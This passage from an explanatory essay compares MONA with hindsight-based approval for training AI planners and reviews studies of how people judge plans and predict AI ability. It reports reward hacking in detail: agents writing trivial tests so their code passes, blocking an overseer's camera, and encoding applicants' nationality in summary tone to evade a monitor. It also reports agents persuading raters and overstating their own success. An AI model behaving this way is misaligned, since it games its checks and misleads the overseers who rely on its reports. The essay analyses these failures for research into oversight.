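The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can take weeks over that estimate, but mustn't base it on what the action led to. That rules out labels like Math-Shepherd's, which score a step by completing the solution and checking the answer.

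Under this objective, the agent gains nothing by setting up a later reward unless the overseer can see why the setup is useful. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to show that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval, for instance by persuading a rater that a bad action is good.

The method also rules out some good strategies. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised top players with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. They first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who had to approve moves in advance would probably have rejected it.

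In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A model judge rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. The code earned a reward for passing the tests. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also trained the test-writing step.

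After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that called Python's sorting function. Over ten training runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more of the reward used in training, but the MONA agents did better on hidden tests of good quality. Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which makes the task somewhat artificial.

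The second environment is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, where a camera sees the box and ends the episode. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then score by pushing both into the hole. With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead behaved as intended, while agents that planned over many steps learned to block the camera.

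The grid also let them vary the quality of the forecast. They added random noise to approval taken from a policy that already behaved well. With noisier approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task, which brought it closer to the point where it started blocking the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some planning horizon gave good performance without hacking. Very noisy approval was worse for safety than no approval, although an agent without approval needed a longer horizon to learn the task.

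However, the experiment tested random noise, whereas a blind rater's mistakes are systematic. It doesn't show how MONA performs when a rater overrates every plan that uses the sticking drawer.

### When a frozen model finishes the job

In the third environment, an agent summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues made up the data so that nationality always predicted the answer that earned the reward, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

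Ordinary training produced agents that scored higher than was possible without using nationality. The monitor almost never found anything because the agents conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant was a teacher earning $61,468 and spending $61,113 a year. When the application listed her as Welsh, the summary described her debts as very low relative to her income. When it listed her as English, with everything else the same, the summary stressed how little money she had left. MONA agents reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to their decisions.

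Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of the approval. A frozen model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent was still trained on one step at a time and had no later step of its own to coordinate with. But reward hacking returned, as the agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone.

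The frozen model had never learned a code for nationality. It tended to accept applicants whose summaries sounded favourable, and the agent learned to use that tendency. A further analysis of the ordinary agents supports this explanation. Early in training, their summaries worked nearly as well on a frozen model as on the agents themselves. Later, the agents developed signals that they could read better than the frozen model could.

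Suppose a planner's reward depends on what a frozen executor achieves, and the score is too high in some cases. If certain wording in a plan makes the executor produce one of those cases, training will favour that wording, even though every plan may look harmless. Freezing the executor prevents the two models from learning a code together, but the planner can still learn what the executor responds to.

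The same influence is good planning when the score is right. Han and colleagues' planner also learned which text helps a frozen executor, but its score came from an automatic check of mathematical answers, which left it little to exploit. The loan agent went wrong because a biased score rewarded it for using nationality.

Looking only one step ahead changes nothing for a planner that writes one plan per job, because it has no later step of its own to prepare for. Only MONA's rule against using outcomes in the approval restricts such a planner. Both parts of MONA matter for a planner that revises its plan during the run.

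### Learning to approve

The approval in the grid experiment came from a policy that already solved the task. Developers would usually have to learn the approval from data, which Heath (2026) tried in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to a run with the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to a run with hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

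| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results that the original project released. Heath ran the third, in which the agent mostly failed to do the task. That agent trained for only 1,536 steps, or about 30 full-length episodes of 50 steps each, compared with about a million steps in the original runs. Its low rate of intended behaviour may therefore have little to do with the quality of the approval.

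The absence of hacking is weak evidence for the same reason. Blocking the camera takes several well-chosen moves, and an agent that can rarely push one box into the hole would seldom make them. Most settings also had only one training run. A full-length run with the same classifiers could produce either a competent agent or one that blocks the camera.

### Where the two papers disagree

Both papers accept that training exploits errors in a rating. In the shopping study, the forecast was unreliable because the customer knew only what the adviser said, while the outcome was easy to judge. In *MONA*'s experiments, the outcome score was unreliable because the tests were weak, the loan labels were biased and the agent could block the camera. Each paper tested its method where the other kind of rating had a serious flaw, so the results don't contradict each other.

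A planner could easily face both flaws. Suppose the kitchen robot's owner scores each run from a photo, and a clean-looking counter earns the plan its full worth. As well as the cloth and the sponge, the planner can now propose a quick wipe followed by laying a towel over the counter. The numbers are invented:

| Plan | Approval from the text alone | Average score from the photo | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
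| Fetch a clean cloth from the drawer | 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Use the sponge | 8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Wipe quickly and lay a towel over the counter | 4 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Training on blind approval favours the cloth and training on the photo favours the towel, but the best plan is the sponge. A rater who sees only the text knows that a towel doesn't clean anything, but doesn't know that the drawer sticks, which the photo shows.

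The papers also differ on whether a planner can influence a simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that an adviser has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, because those errors don't depend on what the adviser says. But the adviser can still benefit from the errors indirectly, by influencing what the customer buys. If the simulator wrongly represents one brand as always having 8K, training will reward an adviser for steering customers towards that brand. The loan agent gained reward in a similarly indirect way when it changed the frozen model's decision, which was then rewarded using a flawed score.

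MONA's weak point is persuasion. Farquhar and colleagues class telling people what they want to hear as a single-step hack, which they say MONA can't prevent. They object that the hindsight proposal invites multi-step hacking, and give the frozen loan model as their example. They expect it to be safer to keep outcomes out of the feedback and deal with persuasion through scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge work they couldn't assess unaided. Their case therefore depends on those methods working well, which the experiments didn't test.

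The two groups also make opposite predictions about more capable AI. Liang and colleagues expect better models to simulate outcomes more accurately and so make feedback more reliable. Farquhar and colleagues expect better agents to find more outcomes that only look good, and to hide how they reached them. Both could happen at once. Whether raters should see outcomes would then depend on whether simulators improve faster than agents learn to exploit them. For the systems of 2025, *MONA* recommends better monitoring rather than its own method. Agents have become much more capable since, so that advice may be out of date.

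Withholding outcomes raises a further problem when a separate model carries out the plan. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would later earn, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, measured by the reward they use. The proof assumes that the same agent also takes the later steps, guided by the expert's approval at each one. A frozen executor takes those steps in its own way. If the overseer approves of opening the drawer because a person could then fetch the cloth, the guarantee doesn't apply to a robot that can't fetch it.

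### Giving raters some of the evidence

An overseer could know the executor well without seeing how the current plan turned out. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval by safety. In the safest, the overseer judges whether an action would help them finish the job personally. In the next, the overseer judges how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent then does. They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, and it allows raters to be told what the executor is generally good at.

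Raters could read, for example, that this robot completes 60 percent of jobs that involve a drawer and 90 percent of those that need only the sponge. With these figures, a careful rater would rank the sponge plan above the cloth plan and still rate the towel plan low. Raters would also give less weight to a claim in the plan that the drawer opens easily, because they would know the robot's recorded success rate on drawer jobs is 60 percent.

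The figures need to come from enough trials. After 20 trials, a measured rate of 60 percent has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above 72 percent, the rate at which the cloth plan equals the sponge plan. After 100 trials, the standard error is about 5 points.

Developers should also collect the figures from a fixed set of plans before training. If they kept updating the figures with the trained planner's own runs, outcomes would influence the ratings again, and judging success from a photo would gradually make towel plans look reliable. Neither paper tested ratings based on a track record. SayCan used fixed success estimates to choose steps, not to inform raters.

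Another possibility is to use outcomes only to train the raters. People could rate a batch of old plans, see how each turned out, and then rate new plans without seeing results. A model judge could also learn from old runs this way. Experiments have tested parts of this. GPT-4.1 learned from the results of past papers to predict which research idea would do better, and Heath's classifiers learned approval from earlier runs, though the planning agent in that test barely learned its task.

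The danger is that a good predictor of scores also predicts when a hack will succeed. *MONA* gives the example of an overseer who consults a prediction market about loan summaries. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high reward and bid the summary up, and the overseer would approve it without knowing why. A rater trained on runs from before the planner learned any such trick is less likely to reward it, but that rater's knowledge goes out of date as the planner changes.

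A third option is to use outcomes only as a veto. Raters score the plan from its text. A bad result cancels the score, but a good result never adds to it. The towel plan could then earn at most 4, however clean the counter looked. The sponge plan would average 7.2 and the cloth plan 6, so in this example the veto ranks all three correctly.

A veto would have helped less in the loan experiment, though neither paper tested one. Suppose raters approve equally of every summary that seems neutral, and a wrong decision cancels the approval. An honest summary would keep its approval 70 percent of the time, because cash flow predicts the rewarded answer that often, while a summary that secretly conveys nationality could keep it every time. The veto would still reward the hidden signal, because it depends on the same biased labels. A veto works better against failures that are obvious and hard to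 disguise, such as a drawer on the floor.

*MONA*'s grid experiment tested a compromise in which real results counted for the next few steps and the overseer's forecast covered everything later. As that window grew, performance tended to improve and the risk of hacking tended to rise. The window could safely be longer in a variant where the agent needed more boxes to block the camera. For the kitchen robot, this compromise could mean recording whether the arm got the drawer open and leaving the rest of the plan to the rater's judgement. The rater would then learn about the sticking drawer, and the photo of the finished counter would not affect the rating. But someone would have to choose the window's length without knowing how many steps the shortest hack takes.

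## What people can judge when they approve an agent's plan

Giving raters an executor's track record helps only if they can use it to judge the plan they are rating. Studies of people who use AI assistants give some evidence on whether people can do this, but the participants were approving plans for their own use, and nobody trained a planner on their answers.

### Six plans and 248 people

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online participants handled six everyday tasks with an AI assistant, including repaying a credit card and booking a holiday. The same language model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, wrote each plan and carried it out, turning each main step into one action in a simulated environment.

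Participants fell into four groups. One could edit the plan before it ran, another could check and correct each action during the run, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. All participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted that running the plan "can provide a correct outcome". The researchers (He et al.) rated each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the run gave the right result.

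The table covers the 63 people who could not change anything. He et al. report how often trust matched plan quality, and the share who trusted each plan can be calculated from that.

| Job | Plan quality | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Changing alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
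| Return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Participants trusted the three flawed plans 86 percent of the time and the three perfect ones 87 percent of the time. He and colleagues think the flawed plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the job required. One participant, who could have edited the plans, wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

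The trip to Japan is the clearest case of a faultless plan that the executor couldn't carry out. When the model ran the plan, it usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. He and colleagues measured trust in a plan against the plan's quality, so they counted the 81 percent of people who trusted this one as well calibrated, even though nearly all of them were wrong about the result. The credit card plan was faulty but usually worked, and people who trusted it were counted as miscalibrated.

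The currency plan failed because it put both trades into one step. The executor performs only one action per step, so it always missed a trade. A human assistant would have made both. The tutorial explained the one-action rule, and participants who could edit plans had a button for splitting a step, but only 10 to 13 percent of them ended up with the correct result. Telling people about an executor's limits may not be enough if they also have to notice where a plan exceeds those limits.

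Editing also did some harm. Average plan quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7, mostly because people changed plans that were already good. In the group that could edit plans but not actions, correct results on the alarm job fell from 95 to 75 percent. Across all six jobs, the four groups got between 47 and 56 percent right, and the differences were not significant. Participants who edited plans found the work more demanding and felt less confident about the plans, but their trust did not match plan quality any better.

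Checking actions during the run raised the share of correct results for the trip to Japan from 6 to 23 percent. Participants could see the itinerary that the executor was about to choose and compare it with the request. They could not have foreseen that choice from the plan.

Across all groups, 717 runs started from a plan with the top rating, and 235 of those, about a third, gave the wrong result. Nearly all of these failures came from wrong details in an action, such as the date or amount, or from the model's failure to produce a valid action. A current model would make far fewer such mistakes, so high trust in its plans would more often be justified.

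The study has other limits. It compared good and flawed plans using only six plans in total. The word "can" is also weak, since someone might believe a plan can work without thinking it probably will. Participants also judged one plan at a time, whereas in preference training people choose the better of two. Someone who trusts both plans might still choose correctly.

### Guessing what a model can do

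Participants would have had to predict this model's abilities from what they had seen of it to foresee that the executor would book the wrong itinerary. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make such predictions. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

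For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, a small language model could partly predict the changes from the text of the questions. People were more likely to revise their estimate after seeing a wrong answer than after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with the actual answers of eight models. Let *y* be 1 if a model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be a person's belief that it will. The match between them is

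$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

averaged over many questions and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight *α* sets how much it matters to expect a failure when one is coming. With *α* = 1, GPT-4 matched expectations best, at 0.569. With *α* = 99, which suits someone who relies on a model only when 99 percent sure, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first at 0.392. The gap is small, and the beliefs came from the small model's predictions of what people would think. Participants also didn't know which model they were judging, so the result can't reflect GPT-4's reputation.

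Vafa and colleagues give an example in which a more capable model is less accurate on the questions people give it. One model can do only arithmetic, and people use it only for that. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Someone who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may reasonably give it all three kinds of question. If the three are equally common, the second model gets two thirds of its questions right and the first gets all of its questions right, though the second still answers twice as many correctly. An executor with uneven abilities can similarly lead people to approve plans that it can't complete.

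In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested one possible reason for such mistakes, that people expect AI to find the same problems hard as people do. They used 414 school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's results had no relation to how difficult people found them. The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results still expected it to do worse on problems that are hard for people, though less strongly than others did when predicting a person's results. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

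Many people did not learn from experience when to use an AI. In another experiment, people made 60 choices between a human and an AI and learned after each one whether their pick had succeeded. Humans solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems, which gives a success rate of 72 percent. When the AI had a name and a human-like style, 55 percent of participants settled on this policy, and 34 percent chose the AI for everything, which gives a success rate of 66 percent. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented the AI as a "black box", 73 percent settled on the best policy and 15 percent chose the AI for everything.

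Almost everyone can easily open a drawer, so a rater who reasons this way won't suspect that opening it is the hard part of the cloth plan. A step that asks the executor to count the letters in a name looks just as safe.

People are also slow to learn how accurate an AI is. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 participants a simulated AI that checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images, with a fixed accuracy for each task. Participants revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified.

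A rater who revises a belief only half as far as the evidence justifies could keep preferring the worse plan. Suppose a rater believes that the robot completes 90 percent of drawer jobs, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from watching ten jobs. The rater then watches ten more, and five succeed. Nine successes from the original belief plus these five make 14 in 20, which would justify a belief of 70 percent. That is below the 72 percent at which the cloth and sponge plans are equally good. A rater who moves only half as far would end up at 80 percent and still prefer the cloth plan.

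Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over from one task to the next. A participant whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy at checking grammar was unrelated to its accuracy at planning travel.

Two other studies are more about predicting behaviour than ability. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people read a chatbot's written instructions and predicted which traits it would show. Their predictions correlated with the measured traits but were significantly off for 11 of the 15, and they tended to overestimate desirable traits and underestimate undesirable ones. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, 2026) found that people predicted an algorithm's behaviour more accurately the closer their idea of its objective was to the real one.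 People mostly had trouble working out the objective, and rarely had trouble applying it once they had. This gives some support to telling raters directly how an executor behaves, although the one-action rule didn't help many of He and colleagues' participants.

An agent's own forecast is a poor substitute for a person's. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time predicted a 77 percent success rate. Newer models were still too optimistic in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks in which each model read the log of its own finished run and forecast its score on hidden tests. Every model's forecasts were too high on average, by 13 to 40 points depending on the model.

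Forecasts of success that are too high can still rank plans correctly. Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts made before a run tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Such forecasts might therefore help a rater compare two plans.

### Plan approval in current products

Some coding tools already have one model write a plan, ask the user to approve it, and pass it to a different model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the "opusplan" setting uses the larger Opus model for planning and switches to Sonnet for execution, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. In November 2026, the setting used Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 for customers on Anthropic's own service. According to a 2025 version of the documentation, Anthropic's *Available models*, Opus handles complex reasoning and architecture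 decisions, and Sonnet writes the code.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that Claude Code blocks edits in plan mode until the user approves a plan. According to an independent guide, The Prompt Shelf's *Claude Code Plan Mode Complete Guide 2026*, the plan typically lists the files that will change, the changes themselves, the tests that need updating, the risks and the order of work. Users can approve the plan, edit it or send it back with comments. They can also choose whether to review each edit afterwards.

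Users can learn a lot from a plan like that about what the code will look like, but little about how often Sonnet completes such work. The list of risks could include a warning about the executor, but Opus would need information about Sonnet's weaknesses to write one. Users may also give Sonnet credit for a plan that Opus wrote, because both models work behind the same interface. Biswas and colleagues found that kind of carry-over between tasks with a single AI, but they didn't test a handover between two models.

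xAI's coding agent has a similar approval screen. According to xAI's *Plan mode*, the agent may edit only the plan file until the user approves, although shell commands can still write to other files. The screen opens even if the plan is empty.

For many users, approving the plan is now the last decision they make before the work is done. Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default on several of its subscriptions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reviews each action in the user's place, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones while Claude looks for another approach. Anthropic reports that in its tests this check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. But a safe command can still be the wrong one, and in He and colleagues' study, people fixed some of the trips to Japan by reviewing individual actions.

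In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people who tried commercial agents formed their ideas of what the agents could do mostly from the results, because the products gave them few clear cues beforehand. Some participants entered only the first step of a task, expecting to give the remaining steps one by one, but the agent treated that step as the whole task.

It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic or xAI trains planners on users' plan approvals. The companies' instructions for plan mode don't settle the question, and the approval button, which gives the agent permission to start, isn't evidence either way.

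### When the executor leaves the plan

That permission covers less than it seems to if the executor then does something else. Oota and colleagues found that a generic executor seldom carried out declared household plans in order, and they saw the same on other tasks. In tests with three language models, the executor kept to the declared order in 28 to 45 percent of runs on one set of web tasks, 42 to 68 percent on another, and 12 to 25 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. These figures are rough because the program that compared each plan with the actions that followed agreed only modestly with human annotators, who agreed no better with each other.

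Plan length had a large effect. In the household tasks, the executor followed 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, but about 1 percent or fewer of those with eight to ten. A detailed plan gives the person approving it more to check, but this kind of executor is less likely to follow it.

Oota and colleagues then had the model choose one of four types of plan and passed the task to an executor built for that type. They also ran every task with every type. The table gives success rates for DeepSeek-V4.

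| How the task was carried out | Household tasks | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Generic executor, no plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| Generic executor, given a plan | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Fixed plan, followed without changes | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Plan revised after each step | 63.3% | 39.5% |
| Subgoals handed to separate workers | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Several plans tried, best run kept | 91.8% | 40.0% |
| Type of plan chosen by the model | 72.1% | 41.5% |

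On software repairs, matching the executor to the best type of plan raised success only from 36 to 44 percent, far less than on household tasks. Both gains depend on knowing in hindsight which type was best. When the model chose the type itself, it succeeded on 72 percent of household tasks and 41.5 percent of software repairs, and its choices suited individual tasks no better than its general preferences would predict. Extra attempts explain only part of the 92 percent. When Oota and colleagues gave the generic executor three attempts and kept the best, trying several plans still scored 12 to 38 points higher, depending on the model.

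The executor in the third row comes closest to carrying out exactly what a person approved, but it gained much less, with almost no gain on software repairs. The more successful executors revise the plan as they go, leave the details to workers or choose between several plans, so a user who approves the first version of the plan sees less of what will eventually run. The first two rows also show that giving the generic executor the plans a person would have approved hardly changed its average success, though good plans may have helped while bad ones did harm.

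Departures can also save a bad plan, as when the kitchen robot finds the drawer stuck and picks up the sponge instead. The cloth plan then gets the credit for a clean counter. Suppose an executor follows its plan in a share *k* of runs and otherwise improvises. If it succeeds with probability *f* when it follows the plan and *g* when it improvises, its overall success rate is

$$k\,f + (1-k)\,g$$

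Suppose an agent follows its plan in 25 percent of runs (*k*) and succeeds 60 percent of the time when it improvises (*g*). A good plan that works 90 percent of the time when followed then succeeds in 67.5 percent of all runs, and a bad one that works 40 percent of the time when followed succeeds in 55 percent. Improvising reduces the gap between the plans from 50 points to 12.5, and detecting the smaller gap takes roughly 16 times as many runs.

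While this executor stays in use, only the smaller gap matters to users, so raters who prefer the bad plan do less damage than you would expect from its faults. When developers switch to an executor that follows plans faithfully, the bad plan's success rate falls from 55 to 40 percent, although neither the plan nor its rating has changed. Developers could predict this drop if they recorded whether each run had followed its plan and compared plans only on the runs that did.
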